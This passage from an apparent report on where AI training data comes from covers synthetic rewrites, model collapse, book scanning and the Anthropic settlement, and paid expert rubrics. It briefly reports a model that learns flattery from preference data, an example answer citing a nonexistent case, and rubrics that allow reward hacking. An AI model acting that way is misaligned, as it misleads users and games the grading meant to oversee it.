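Models trained only on the original text started to get worse once the training budget exceeded three epochs. Models trained on a mixture that included rewrites kept improving for longer and reached a lower loss at every size, from 550 million to 3 billion parameters. For the largest model, the best share of rewrites rose from 13 percent at the smallest budget to 71 percent at the largest. On question-answering tests, however, repeating the original text was better until the budget exceeded six epochs.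 Rewriting also helped less when the original text came from the DCLM corpus instead of FineWeb-Edu.

Earlier experiments gave a simpler rule of about 30 percent rephrased text. Roberts and colleagues report that share for the best mixtures in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025), which describes more than a thousand models. Training on rephrased text alone was worse than training on human text. That study did not count rewriting against the budget, so its 30 percent can't be compared directly with the 32 percent from 2026, and their agreement is partly a coincidence. The best share depends on the budget, the subject and how much human text is left.

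Generating more synthetic text by the same method also yields little beyond a certain point. Roberts and colleagues describe a 2025 study in which Qin and colleagues used a model with 123 billion parameters to generate mathematics text from web documents. Models with 1 to 8 billion parameters improved as they trained on more of this text, but the gains levelled off at around 300 billion tokens.

### Is rewritten text new data?

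A rewrite can help a model in three ways, and they relieve a shortage of text to different degrees.

Rewriting cannot replace new human observations, because a faithful rewrite of the bee article contains no facts about bees that the original lacked. A model can infer some consequences from existing text, and those may be useful, but it cannot infer how many hives died last winter if nobody recorded the number.

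Presenting the same content in a new way can still help a model learn more of it. The best evidence comes from experiments in which the rewriter knows almost nothing beyond the corpus. In Roberts and colleagues' second experiment, the only outside help was 7 million tokens of rewritten examples. They also cite Yang and colleagues, who trained a text generator on the corpus and found that its documents improved a 3-billion-parameter model. Kim and colleagues got an improvement without giving the generator any instructions. They trained a 300-million-parameter model, sampled text from it, and trained a new model of the same size on the real and generated text together. The new model was better than both the first one and the best model of that size trained on real text alone.

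A model does not learn everything in its training text, and a second model that starts from different random parameters learns different patterns. Training the second model on the first one's output therefore works a little like forming an ensemble, so it can help even though the second model has no source of knowledge that the first one lacked.

**Knowledge from a stronger generator.** A rewriter can also add knowledge it learned elsewhere. In Roberts and colleagues' first experiment, the best training data for mathematics and code eventually consisted entirely of rewrites. The rewriter, SmolLM2, had trained on specialised collections of mathematics and code, while FineWeb-Edu has little of either, so some of that knowledge probably reached the new model through the rewrites. This process, called distillation, helps a developer who is behind, but the knowledge still came from text that people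 wrote, and the developer of the strongest model has no stronger model to distil from.

Comparing rewriters of different sizes is a rough way to separate these effects. If most of the benefit came from the rewriter's knowledge, larger rewriters should be much better. Roberts and colleagues cite two studies by Maini and colleagues that found otherwise. In the first, a rewriter with 1.8 billion parameters provided most of the benefit of one with 7 billion. In the second, at the scale of a trillion tokens, going beyond about 3 billion parameters added little. For general web text, then, presentation seems to matter more than the rewriter's knowledge.

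This also means that rewriting uses little of a large developer's compute. Producing 10 trillion tokens with a 3-billion-parameter rewriter takes about 1.2 × 10^23 operations, or roughly 0.1 percent of a training run of 10^26 operations. The main limit is how many useful versions of the same document there are, and none of these experiments measured that at the scale of a frontier model.

### Model collapse

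The best-known objection to training on model-written text is that models will get worse if they learn from each other. Shumailov and colleagues named this problem "model collapse" in 2023. They trained a model on human data, trained a second model on the first one's output, and so on. Rare content disappeared first, and later models produced an increasingly narrow range of text.

When each model trains only on the previous model's output, rare topics disappear one after another while common ones survive. Suppose one document in 10,000 mentions a rare bee parasite, and a model reproduces that frequency perfectly. If it generates 10,000 documents, there is a 37 percent chance that none of them mentions the parasite. In that case, a model trained only on those documents will never learn about it, and neither will any later model in the chain.

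The outcome depends on whether model-written text replaces the human text or adds to it. For complete replacement, *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) proves that collapse is unavoidable in a simplified setting, where each model fits a bell curve (in many dimensions) to samples from the one before. It measures the distance between the final distribution and the original on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). The expected distance is at least

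1 − exp(−c × T² × d/n)

where T is the number of generations, d is the number of dimensions that matter, n is the smallest sample used in any generation, and c is a constant. Larger samples slow the process down, but ten times as many generations need a hundred times as many samples to keep the bound where it was.

*Context Collapse* (2026) describes a proof by Gerstgrasser and colleagues that the drift stays within a fixed limit if developers add synthetic text to the human text instead of replacing it. It also describes experiments on several kinds of model that are consistent with the proof. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) adds a condition from another study, that the share of human data must stay high enough. Developers have no reason to throw away their human text, so complete replacement poorly describes what they do.

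A stronger version of the objection applies even when most of the data is human. *Context Collapse* reports a proof by Dohmatob and colleagues that as little as 0.1 percent synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its training set grows. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, a 2025 study, reports a small experiment in which as little as 1 percent synthetic data led to collapse in a model with 124 million parameters trained on a dataset called BabyStories. But the study's own models, with up to 3 billion parameters, showed no sign of degradation after training once on a mixture of human and rephrased text, and Roberts and colleagues' best large model was trained on data that included 32 percent rewrites. The theory could still be right about much larger training runs. The type of synthetic text also matters. The 2025 study did see patterns like collapse with "textbook-style"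 text, which a model composes more freely than a paraphrase.

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as collapse. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) defines it as an error much higher than the same amount of natural data would give. By that standard, synthetic text could cause collapse and still be worth using, because a developer who has run out of human text has to choose between synthetic text, more repetition and a smaller training set. Roberts and colleagues compared these options with 5 billion tokens and found that the rewrites worked better.

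Nearly all the encouraging results come from a single round of generation. On the public web there are many rounds, because people post model-written text, crawlers collect it, and the next models train on it, often without anyone knowing which pages are synthetic. Roberts and colleagues avoided the problem by using only pages that crawlers had saved before 2023. Any developer can do the same, because the archives still exist, but those pages don't cover later events, discoveries or software. For recent material, developers have to find human text in a web that contains more and more synthetic pages, or get it directly from the people who write it.

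## Books, licensed archives and private records

People have written a great deal that web crawlers cannot collect, including printed books, subscription archives, conversations with chatbots and files on company computers. AI companies can get some of it by buying copies, signing licences or setting terms for their own products that let them use customers' text. Other text is free for anyone to use because its owner released it under an open licence or its copyright has expired. Much of that text is in library scans and PDF archives that ordinary web corpora leave out.

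### Access and creation

An AI company that licenses existing text, such as a publisher's archive, can add it to its training data only once. A company that pays chemists to write new answers can keep ordering more for as long as it has money and can find chemists.

OpenAI and the data company Handshake AI have asked contractors to upload real files from past or current jobs, according to a Wired report summarised in Outlook Business' *OpenAI Asks Contractors to Upload Real-World Work to Train Next-Gen AI Agents*. Contractors submit finished work, such as a presentation or a code repository, along with the request that led to it.

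For example, a former analyst might upload a spreadsheet that values a shipping company and add a paragraph describing what the manager had asked for. The spreadsheet already existed, so OpenAI is paying for access to it. The paragraph is commissioned, because the analyst wrote it for OpenAI. If the analyst instead built a new spreadsheet about an invented shipping company, the whole example would be commissioned, even though the skill came from the old job.

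The difference also matters legally, because the old employer may own the original spreadsheet. OpenAI tells contractors to remove confidential and personal details first, and gives them a tool for this called "Superstar Scrubbing". Legal experts cited by Storyboard18 see a serious risk in relying on contractors to recognise what is confidential.

### Licences from publishers and forums

Reddit told investors in 2024 that it had signed data-licensing contracts lasting two to three years and worth $203 million in total. That year News Corp, which owns the Wall Street Journal, signed a five-year agreement with OpenAI, reportedly worth more than $250 million. We can't turn these sums into a price per token of training data, because the companies did not say how much text the agreements covered, and such agreements can also include the right to show current posts or articles to users.

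Book prices are clearer. In late 2024 the publisher HarperCollins offered some nonfiction authors a three-year AI training licence at $5,000 a title, split equally between author and publisher. A 90,000-word book has about 120,000 tokens, so $50 million would buy licences for 10,000 such books, or 1.2 billion tokens. A trillion tokens would take 8.3 million books and cost about $42 billion. At this price, a developer could license a small collection for its quality, but not enough books to noticeably increase the volume of pretraining data.

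### Books bought and scanned

Anthropic found a much cheaper way to get books. Its history with books is unusually well documented because three authors sued the company. This and the next few paragraphs draw mainly on the fair-use ruling in that case, *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC* (2025), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

In 2021 and 2022 Anthropic downloaded more than seven million copies of books from pirate libraries. It later became uneasy about training on them, and in February 2024 it hired Tom Turvey, who had run partnerships for Google's book-scanning project, to obtain "all the books in the world". Turvey asked major publishers about licences but let the conversations lapse. Anthropic then bought millions of print books, many of them second-hand. Contractors cut off the bindings, scanned the pages and threw the paper away.

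Anthropic called this work Project Panama and spent tens of millions of dollars on it within about a year, according to a *Washington Post* article excerpted by Price (2026). The final cost and number of books are concealed in the public documents, but Harici reports that one vendor proposed scanning 500,000 to two million books in six months. If Anthropic spent $30 million on three million books, each one cost $10. A trillion tokens would then cost about $83 million, one five-hundredth of the cost at HarperCollins's price.

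Anthropic trained on only some of the books it scanned. The court record describes two models whose training data included different selections of these books, each a fraction of the total. The company valued books for their well-checked facts, clear organisation and good writing. Judge William Alsup noted that it could have managed without them by spending more on alternatives, such as staff writers to produce examples of good prose.

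Alsup ruled in June 2025 that training on the books was fair use, the part of US copyright law that allows some copying without permission. Scanning the purchased books was also fair use, because each file replaced a paper copy Anthropic had owned, and the company did not distribute the files. But he found that fair use did not cover building a permanent library from pirated copies. The authors had not claimed that Claude gave users copies of their work, so the ruling does not decide whether that would be legal. Other judges do not have to follow the ruling, and the parties settled before an appeals court could review it.

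Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle claims over the pirated copies, or about $3,000 for each of 482,460 books. The court approved the terms on July 20, 2026, in its *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026). The payment compensates the owners for past copying and is not a licence. The owners gave up their claims over past downloading and training, but kept any claims over what Claude writes and over anything Anthropic did on or after August 25, 2025.

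Owners had claimed 440,490 of the books by April 2026. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) calculates a payment of $3,127 per claimed book after legal fees and other costs. By default, the author and publisher share this equally if their contract is still in force.

The official Anthropic Copyright Settlement website announced that the first payments, about 70 percent of each award, would go out in the week of November 23, 2026. Entangled Text's *Anthropic's $81.3 billion IPO makes the last $450 million owed to authors* (2026) puts these payments at about $2,204 per book. It also reports that Anthropic's November stock-market listing made the company's final $450 million due within 30 days. Without the listing, Anthropic could have waited until September 2027.

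Two law firms are appealing their exclusion from the legal fees, and a class member has filed a notice of appeal against the settlement. About 100 authors and publishers who opted out have filed their own lawsuits.

Alsup's ruling gives US developers a reason to buy used books instead of negotiating licences, and there are signs of wider demand. *This Dutch bookseller thought a request for 3,000 copies* (Sataua, 2026) reported in July 2026 that a company called 2077AI had asked Dutch booksellers for 3,001 titles, mostly recent academic books, and a quote for shipping them to China. The company did not explain the request, so any connection to AI training is unconfirmed.

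### Conversations and coding sessions

AI companies also collect text from their own users. Terms that Anthropic announced in August 2025 allow it to train on conversations and coding sessions from its consumer plans if the user leaves the training setting on, and to keep that data for up to five years. The terms do not cover business customers or developers who use Claude through its API. OpenAI's 2025 rules similarly allowed training on consumer ChatGPT conversations unless the user opted out, and excluded business data by default.

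OpenAI said in mid-2025 that people sent ChatGPT about 2.5 billion prompts a day. If the average prompt had 50 tokens, users would write about 46 trillion tokens a year, nearly twice the size of Beam's training set. But the 50-token average is a guess, and many prompts are near-copies of each other or contain text pasted from elsewhere. We also don't know how many users opt out or how much of the remaining text OpenAI uses, so there is no reliable figure for how much training data these prompts add.

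These records may be more useful for their structure than their volume. In a coding session, a programmer asks for a change, the model edits some files, and the programmer accepts the result, corrects it or starts again. The web has few such records. The programmer's reaction also provides a free judgement of the model's work. However, the model wrote much of the session, so training on that part would be training on synthetic data.

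### Company archives and reconstructed workflows

Office work produces emails, contracts, spreadsheets, support tickets and several drafts of most documents, but companies publish very little of this material. The best-known public collection of company email is still Enron's, about half a million messages that a US regulator released after the energy company collapsed in 2001. At 300 tokens a message, it has only about 150 million tokens.

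Recordings of people's screens capture even more of the work. A finished budget shows only the result, while a recording also shows which files an accountant opened, which figures looked wrong and how the accountant corrected them. A model meant to operate a computer could learn from those steps. But a recording can also capture passwords, clients' details and messages from colleagues who never agreed to be recorded. AI companies and their suppliers disclose little about purchases of company archives and recordings, so there are no reliable figures for the amounts or prices.

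Employers have good reasons not to sell their files, which contain trade secrets and information that clients gave them in confidence. A model trained on the files might also help competitors or replace the service the employer sells. Brendan Foody, chief executive of the data supplier Mercor, made this last point in October 2025 when explaining why AI companies hire former employees of banks, consultancies and law firms.

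A former bank employee cannot legally pass on the bank's files but can usually use the general skills learned there. An AI company might pay a former banker to invent a client, write the kind of messy request a manager would send, build the spreadsheets and list the mistakes a junior colleague would make. The result can be more useful than the original file, because archives often record a decision without the reasons for it. But it depends on one person's memory and may be tidier than real work. Because the company is paying for new material, the cost depends on experts' time.

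### Openly licensed and public-domain text

Developers can avoid payment and most copyright disputes by using text that anyone may copy. The strictest large collection is the Common Pile, which Kandpal, Lester and colleagues assembled from 30 sources (*The Common Pile v0.1*, 2025). Its eight terabytes include research papers, court decisions, patents, old books, computer code and transcripts of 470,000 hours of video. The team accepted only public-domain text and text under licences that let anyone use, change and share it for any purpose, so they excluded text licensed only for noncommercial use.

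Openly licensed text is hard to find on the web. FineWeb's open licence, for example, covers the collection but not the individual pages, which still belong to their authors. A Creative Commons notice on a page may apply only to one photograph. Kandpal and colleagues searched 52 Common Crawl snapshots for such notices, then checked the thousand largest sites by hand and kept only those where the licence covered everything. They also left out all model-written text, because it is unsettled whether text from a model trained on unlicensed works can be openly licensed.

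Common Corpus is about as large but covers many more languages. It contains 2.0 trillion tokens, most of them in the public domain, according to Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues in *Common Corpus* (2025). They found that less than 2 percent of the pages from FineWeb's thousand largest sites were also in it, so most of its text would be new to a model trained on web pages.

Libraries hold text that is even less likely to be online. *Institutional Books — Enriched Text* (Lowry-Duda, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2026) describes 983,004 scanned volumes from Harvard Library with 242 billion tokens, or 217 billion after cleaning. Gifts from Microsoft and OpenAI supported the first release, according to *Institutional Books 1.0* (2025). About half the text is in languages other than English.

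The Harvard books are the main source for TypewriterLM, a model with 7.2 billion parameters trained only on English from before 1913. Its corpus has 54 billion tokens, fewer than the 144 billion needed under the rule of 20 tokens per parameter. *The German Commons* (Gienapp et al., 2025) presents 154 billion tokens of openly licensed German text.

Kandpal and colleagues compared their filtered Common Pile corpus with others by training models with 1.7 billion parameters on 28 billion tokens each. It did better than three earlier openly licensed corpora, including Common Corpus, on every test. The results against unlicensed text were mixed. The Common Pile model scored highest on MMLU's exam questions and on school science, but the FineWeb model scored highest on most of the other tests, with a large gap on everyday situations. Open licences are common for research papers and government documents,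 but rare for personal blogs and writing about hobbies or sport.

The team then trained two models with 7 billion parameters. The first used a trillion tokens and beat models of the same size and training length, including Meta's first Llama, on more than half the tests. The second used two trillion tokens and was competitive with Llama 2, even though its training data repeated some sources up to 16 times. Qwen3 8B, trained on 36 trillion tokens, beat both on most tests. Openly licensed text was therefore good enough to match the 2023 models trained on unlicensed text, but there is too little of it to train a model for as long as Qwen3.

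Smaller models show a similar pattern. *Anchored Decoding* (2026) ranks TinyComma, a 1.8-billion-parameter model trained only on the Common Pile, first among openly licensed models of its size but behind models trained on unlicensed text. Langlais and colleagues call their two small models comparable to others of their size, though the one with 1.2 billion parameters scored below Google's Gemma 3 1B in all 13 languages of one comparison.

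Looser licensing rules bring better results. The MixtureVitae corpus has only 211 billion tokens, but Nguyen, May and colleagues (2025) found that a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on it for 300 billion tokens outperformed one trained on FineWeb-Edu and came close to one trained on DCLM-Baseline. The corpus includes government web pages without explicit licences, rewritten web text, and exercises generated by openly licensed models. Those models may have learned from unlicensed text, a risk that Kandpal and colleagues chose to avoid. The exercises also resemble test questions, so the result is weaker evidence of how well models can perform when trained on openly licensed human writing.

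### How many tokens these sources could add

Book counts can be used to estimate token counts roughly. The lower figures below assume 120,000 tokens per book, and the higher ones use the Harvard average of 246,000, which comes from older, often longer volumes. For the Common Pile, the lower figure is Langlais and colleagues' count, and the higher one is its raw size divided by four bytes per token.

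| Source | Amount | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Common Corpus | | 2.0 trillion |
| Common Pile | 8 terabytes | 1 to 2 trillion |
| Institutional Books | 983,004 volumes | 0.24 trillion |
| German Commons | | 0.15 trillion |
| Books in the vendor's proposal to Anthropic | 0.5 to 2 million | 0.06 to 0.5 trillion |
| A larger scanning project | 10 million books | 1.2 to 2.5 trillion |
| Every book, by Google's 2010 estimate | 130 million books | 16 to 32 trillion |

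The four open collections total at most 4.4 trillion tokens, or 4 to 7 percent of the estimated 60 to 100 trillion tokens of distinct public text. They add less than that to the public stock because Common Corpus and the Common Pile share sources, and research papers and open-source code were already online. An open licence changes who may safely use the material that was already online but doesn't increase the total.

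Scanned books would mostly add new text to the stock. Ten million of them would increase it by 1 to 4 percent, and all 130 million books in the world would increase it by 16 to 53 percent. No buyer could add nearly that much, because many books survive only in libraries that would not let anyone cut them up, and many of the 130 million are new editions or translations of the same work.

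## Expert answers, comparisons and rubrics made to order

AI companies can pay lawyers, doctors, engineers and other specialists to write answers, judgements and reasoning that no archive contains. Most of this commissioned text goes into post-training. The companies usually order it from data suppliers such as Mercor, Scale AI and Surge AI, which find the experts and manage their work.

### What the experts write

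A company that wants its model to give better legal advice can order several products from the same lawyer:

| Product | What the lawyer supplies | Training method | What one unit teaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | A complete answer | Supervised fine-tuning | How to write one good answer |
| Preference comparison | A choice between two model answers | A reward model, or direct preference optimization | Which answer is better, but not why |
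| Rubric | A list of criteria for scoring answers | Reinforcement learning | What any good answer to one question needs |
| Step-by-step correction | Written reasoning, or a fix for the first wrong step | Supervised fine-tuning, or a reward model that scores steps | How to get to the answer |

A lawyer's 500-word demonstration gives the model about 670 tokens to predict. This is a lot of detail about a single answer, and the model may copy the lawyer's style without learning the law.

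A comparison contains at most one bit of information, because the lawyer only chooses between two answers. Direct preference optimization uses this loss for each pair:

−ln σ(βΔ), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

Δ measures how far training has moved the model towards the preferred answer and away from the rejected one, compared with a frozen copy of the model from before this stage. The constant β is often 0.1. With that value, the loss falls from 0.69 at the start, when Δ is 0, to 0.13 if Δ reaches 20. The formula doesn't include the lawyer's reason for preferring an answer, so the model can learn the wrong lesson. *Feeding the machine* (2025), an article in The Verge, describes a model that learns to tell users they have made an excellent point instead of checking its facts.

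A rubric avoids some of this ambiguity because it lists the reasons. A grader can also use it to score any number of new answers to the same question, while a comparison covers only two.

Corrections deal with the reasoning behind an answer. In *The Laid-off Scientists and Lawyers Training AI to Steal Their Careers* (2026), the journalist Josh Dzieza describes contractors who write out each step they took, in the voice of a chatbot thinking to itself, to produce what the industry calls a reasoning trace.

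### Scoring a legal answer

In this invented example, an engineer in California has signed a contract that forbids working for a competitor for a year after leaving. The engineer asks whether the clause rules out a job at a rival company.

The lawyer explains that section 16600 of California's Business and Professions Code voids such clauses for employees. The law makes an exception for people who sell a business, but the engineer has not sold one. The engineer can therefore accept the job, but must not take the old employer's trade secrets, and should have a lawyer read the contract before resigning.

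A model correctly answers that the clause is void under section 16600 and recommends seeing a lawyer. But it cites a court case that does not exist and leaves out the exception and the trade secrets.

The lawyer's rubric could follow the scheme that Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues (2025), in *PRBench*, used for a Scale AI test of legal and financial reasoning. For each criterion, an expert first chooses a level of importance and then a weight between −10 and 10. Criteria worth 8 to 10 points are essential, and negative weights are for faults. Real rubrics in PRBench have 10 to 30 criteria, but six are enough here:

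| Criterion | Weight | Does it apply to the model's answer? | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concludes that the clause is void | 10 | Yes | 10 |
| Warns against taking trade secrets | 7 | No | 0 |
| Names section 16600 | 5 | Yes | 5 |
| Explains why the exception does not apply | 4 | No | 0 |
| Suggests that a lawyer read the contract | 2 | Yes | 2 |
| Cites a case that does not exist | −8 | Yes | −8 |

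The model earns 9 of 28 points, for a score of 0.32. Without the invented case it would have scored 0.61, and if it had also included the trade-secret warning, it would have scored 0.86. If the model gave all three answers during reinforcement learning, their average score would be 0.60. A common training method compares each score with this average, so it would make the best answer more likely and the worst less likely, and barely change the likelihood of the middle one.

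Some rubrics use a simpler reward. Mehta, Panavas and colleagues (2026), in *ComplexConstraints and Beyond*, a study from Surge AI, define it as

r = R + αB − βP

where R is the share of required criteria the answer meets, B is the share of bonus criteria it meets, and P is the share of penalty criteria it violates. The constants α and β set the size of the bonus and the penalty (this β is unrelated to the one above). If the five positive criteria in the example are required and β is 0.3, the flawed answer gets 3/5 − 0.3 = 0.3. This is close to its weighted score, but now leaving out the trade-secret warning costs no more than forgetting to suggest a lawyer.

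### From order to delivery

A project often starts when a developer finds a weakness in its model. In Dzieza's example, the model is weak in chemistry, so the developer pays a supplier to find chemists. People in the data industry told The Verge that developers order tens to hundreds of thousands of rubrics for one training run.

The supplier then recruits workers. A former journalist, whom Dzieza calls Katya, answered a LinkedIn advertisement for copywriting work paying at least $45 an hour. The advertisement led her to Mercor, where an AI interviewer named Melvin interviewed her on camera about her résumé. A few weeks later Mercor offered her a job, which required a background check and monitoring software on her computer. Managers referred to the developer only as "the client".

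Hundreds of people on Katya's project were writing requests, ideal answers and checklists of criteria, and each task took several hours. Some projects pay only for "stumpers", requests that the developer's model gets wrong. A model learns nothing through reinforcement learning from a task it always passes or always fails. Stumpers get harder to write as models improve. A linguist told Dzieza that he used to submit three or four rubrics a week, but by late 2025 he was lucky to finish one.

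Writing good criteria also takes care. Mehta and colleagues describe a user who asks for help improving their Spanish while fluently summarising an economics article in Spanish. A rubric based on a literal reading of the request would reward lists of beginner's vocabulary. Surge's experts therefore read several model answers and restate what the user wants before writing criteria. According to *Feeding the machine*, people often spend ten hours or more refining one rubric.

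At Surge, one expert drafts the task with a reference answer and a rubric, and a second expert reviews it. A senior reviewer settles disagreements. The rubric's author also tests each criterion on the model that will grade answers. The author grades an answer by hand and checks that the model gives the same verdict, then edits the answer so that the correct verdict changes and checks that the model's verdict changes too. One criterion required a poem to avoid alliteration, and the model marked the words "his heart" as a violation. The author had to specify that only deliberate repetition of stressed consonants counted.

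The supplier delivers a finished batch and often pauses the project while the developer trains a model on it and measures the effect. The developer may then order more, change the instructions, ask for a narrower group of experts, such as organic chemists only, or stop.

### From cheap labels to professional fees

Early data work needed little expertise. In the early 2010s, people on the website Amazon Mechanical Turk earned pennies for labelling pictures of cats and dogs. Contractors later drew boxes around stop signs for self-driving cars.

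Labelling language requires more background knowledge. Contrary Research (2026), which writes reports for investors, describes how Surge rechecked Google's GoEmotions, a collection of Reddit posts labelled by emotion. Workers in India had labelled the posts for Google. Surge judged 30 percent of the labels severely wrong, including "love" for a sarcastic post about cold McDonald's food. Surge sells more careful labelling, so it stood to gain from this result, but the example is convincing.

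Chatbots then created work that only specialists could do, such as judging medical advice. In early 2024 Scale AI asked Mercor for 1,200 software engineers. Suppliers now advertise for nuclear engineers, chefs, police sergeants and experts in teenage humour.

Pay varies widely. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) gives the rates Bloomberg found in recruiters' advertisements in October 2026. The table also includes rates from Contrary Research for Data Annotation (Surge's contractor platform) and from Dzieza for a Mercor project.

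| Work | Hourly pay |
|---|---|
| Tagging Instagram videos for Meta, late 2025 | $21, then $16 |
| General work at Data Annotation, August 2026 | $25 to $50 |
| Engineering, law, medicine or finance at Data Annotation, August 2026 | $75 to $150 |
| Software engineering, October 2026 | up to $120 |
| Condensed matter physics, October 2026 | $170 |
| Civil rights law, October 2026 | $400 |

Few contractors can be working full days at the highest rates. Mercor pays 30,000 contractors a total of more than $4 million a day, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026). That averages about $133 each, which the civil rights lawyer would earn in 20 minutes.

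Nobody has a reliable count of the whole workforce. Surge has more than a million contractors in 50 countries, and Scale AI claims over 700,000 people with degrees. But many people sign up with several suppliers, and registering does not guarantee work. On Prolific, a British platform for data work, experts now make up 30 percent of participants.

### Cancellations and monitoring

Dzieza interviewed more than 30 workers, most of them under pseudonyms. Their accounts agree on many points, though they are not a random sample. Mercor paused Katya's first project two days after she started and cancelled it a few days later. Her next offer came at 6:30 on a Sunday evening, with an introductory call 45 minutes after she signed. Nearly everyone Dzieza spoke to about Mercor said that demands rose and pay fell as projects went on.

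In November 2025 Mercor ended a project in which about 5,000 workers tagged videos for Meta, and invited them to do the same job for $16 an hour instead of $21. The new rate was below the minimum wage in California and some other states. Surge's contractors sometimes learn they have lost their work only when they log in and find no tasks, which they call "the dash of death".

Mercor uses a program called Insightful to record what contractors do on their computers. It can deduct time it classes as unproductive, and it prompts contractors to confirm they are working if they stop typing for a few minutes. A television writer told Dzieza that he turned it off while reading instructions and worked unpaid, because he feared being fired for missing the target time.

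Suppliers reply they need the software to count hours accurately and to stop contractors from using AI. Mercor's spokesperson, Heidi Hagberg, told Dzieza that project work can pause or end at any time as clients' needs change, and that many complaints came from people who expected something like a full-time job. A senior employee of another large supplier said developers give suppliers little warning either. Some people earn well from the work, including a playwright who makes $10,000 a month.

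By March 2026, workers had filed three class actions against Mercor in six months. They argue that the company controls them so closely that they are employees, entitled to overtime pay and other protections. Surge and Scale AI have faced similar suits.

### Checking the work

The most thorough check is to have a second expert repeat the task without seeing the first expert's work. In *RubricBench*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had two people write each rubric independently, and a senior reviewer kept only the criteria they agreed on. This removes personal quirks, but it can also remove an important point that only one writer noticed.

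*LexRubric* (2026), a set of legal tasks, merges rubrics by several legal experts and then tests the merged rubrics automatically. Three models of different sizes answer each question. If a small model clearly outscores a larger one, the team inspects the rubric for faults.

Suppliers also measure how often reviewers agree. Two people who choose between two answers at random will agree about half the time, so researchers often correct for chance with Cohen's kappa:

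κ = (p − c)/(1 − c)

Here p is the share of cases in which the reviewers agree, and c is the share expected by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) report that two members of their team agreed on 80 percent of comparisons between chatbot answers, a kappa of 0.58. For summaries they agreed on 60 percent, a kappa of 0.21.

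Professionals often disagree about whether an answer meets a criterion, even when they think the criterion is sound. In PRBench, independent experts accepted 93.9 percent of the criteria as valid, though approving a criterion is easier than thinking of one. When two experts used the rubrics to grade the same model answers, their kappa was 0.59.

Audits catch some of the remaining mistakes. Scale AI's team reviewed a random sample of PRBench by hand, and Data Annotation gives its contractors hidden quizzes.

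None of these checks reliably detects contractors who submit model-written work. Suppliers forbid it, but their employees told Dzieza that they constantly struggle to screen it out. One contractor, a retail expert, had to write requests that a model would fail to handle. Mercor cut her target time from eight hours to five and then to three and a half. She turned off the monitoring software, asked ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot for help, and had another chatbot make the result sound more human. Blind second solutions are a weak defence because two contractors who consult the same chatbot will tend to agree. A developer could therefore pay an expert's rate for text it could have generated itself for almost nothing.

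### What expert data adds to a model

Surge reports one of the largest gains from a small set of expert tasks. Mehta and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a model with 4 billion parameters on about 900 tasks, each with 10 to 40 expert-written criteria:

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria met on new tasks from the same collection | 57.9 percent | 73.4 percent |
| Tasks passed in AdvancedIF, Meta's test of following instructions | 28.2 percent | 36.6 percent |
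| Tasks passed in MultiChallenge, a test of long conversations | 41.1 percent | 51.2 percent |

On the first test, an older model from the same family, about 60 times larger, scored 73.9 percent without this training. The results come from a single training run by a company that sells such data. The experiment shows that 900 well-made tasks can greatly improve a small model. Mehta and colleagues did not train a second model on the same tasks with model-written rubrics, so it is unclear how much of the improvement depended on experts.

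*Autorubric* (2026) reports a smaller gain. Its researchers trained a similar model on about 320 prompts with an average of seven expert-approved criteria each, and the model's average score rose from 0.756 to 0.795. The true gain is probably smaller, because they picked the best of ten versions using the same prompts that produced the final score.

A small hand-made training set can match a larger automatically generated one. In *AirQA* (2025), which tests models on questions about AI research, a model's average score rose from 15.2 to 20.0 after training on 400 hand-made examples, and to 19.7 after training on 1,000 automatically generated ones instead. But the hand-made set took 133 hours to produce, at 20 minutes per example, while the automatic set took less than six hours, at 20 seconds per example.

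Banerjee and colleagues compared human and model-written preference data at equal cost. They estimated $1.30 for a human comparison and one to two cents for a synthetic one, then trained three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and had a stronger model judge the results. Human data never did better than synthetic data at the same budget. On helpfulness, synthetic data gave most of its benefit within the first few hundred dollars and then levelled off. Human data kept improving the models as spending rose, and at $13,000 it beat the best synthetic result for two of the three. On summaries, human data never matched the best synthetic result.

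Training on small amounts of human data could even make a model worse. Alibaba's Qwen model won 41 percent of comparisons on summaries before training, 20 percent after 230 human examples and 53 percent after 12,000. One human dataset, which inferred people's preferences from Reddit votes, left all three models worse than they were before training. These results are strong reasons not to buy ordinary comparisons in small quantities. They are weaker evidence about data from lawyers and doctors, because $1.30 is the price of crowd work and the tasks did not require professional knowledge.

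Models are already good at applying criteria. In PRBench, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 agreed with the experts about as well as they agreed with each other, with a kappa of 0.61. Choosing the criteria is harder for them. Zhang and colleagues gave model graders pairs of answers and either a human-written or a model-generated rubric. The graders picked the better answer 27 percentage points more often with the human rubrics. The team chose difficult pairs, such as ones where the worse answer was longer or more polished, so the gap is probably smaller on ordinary answers.

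*RubricRAG* (2026) also found that generated medical rubrics lacked the detailed clinical criteria in human-written ones. *RubricArmor* (2026) describes generated rubrics that omitted essential requirements, so poor answers could get full marks. Reinforcement learning would then teach the model to write such answers, a form of reward hacking.

A developer could save money by having an expert write only a reference answer and leaving the rubric's criteria to a model. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), a Scale AI study, models wrote better rubrics for training when they could see a reference answer.

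*Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) starts from existing expert writing. Its researchers found that current graders can prefer AI text to expert prose, so training with those graders would reinforce the AI's style. They instead train a model to write rubrics that score the experts as far as possible above the model they want to improve. They use these rubrics for reinforcement learning, generate new ones against the improved model, and stop when no rubric can separate it from the experts. For subjects with plenty of good published writing, this could reduce the need to commission rubrics.

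## Practice tasks with automatic graders

A rubric can score a written answer, but much professional work is done with software. Programmers run tests, and accountants correct spreadsheets. To train models for such work, AI companies buy practice tasks with automatic graders.

### Environments, tasks, graders and attempts

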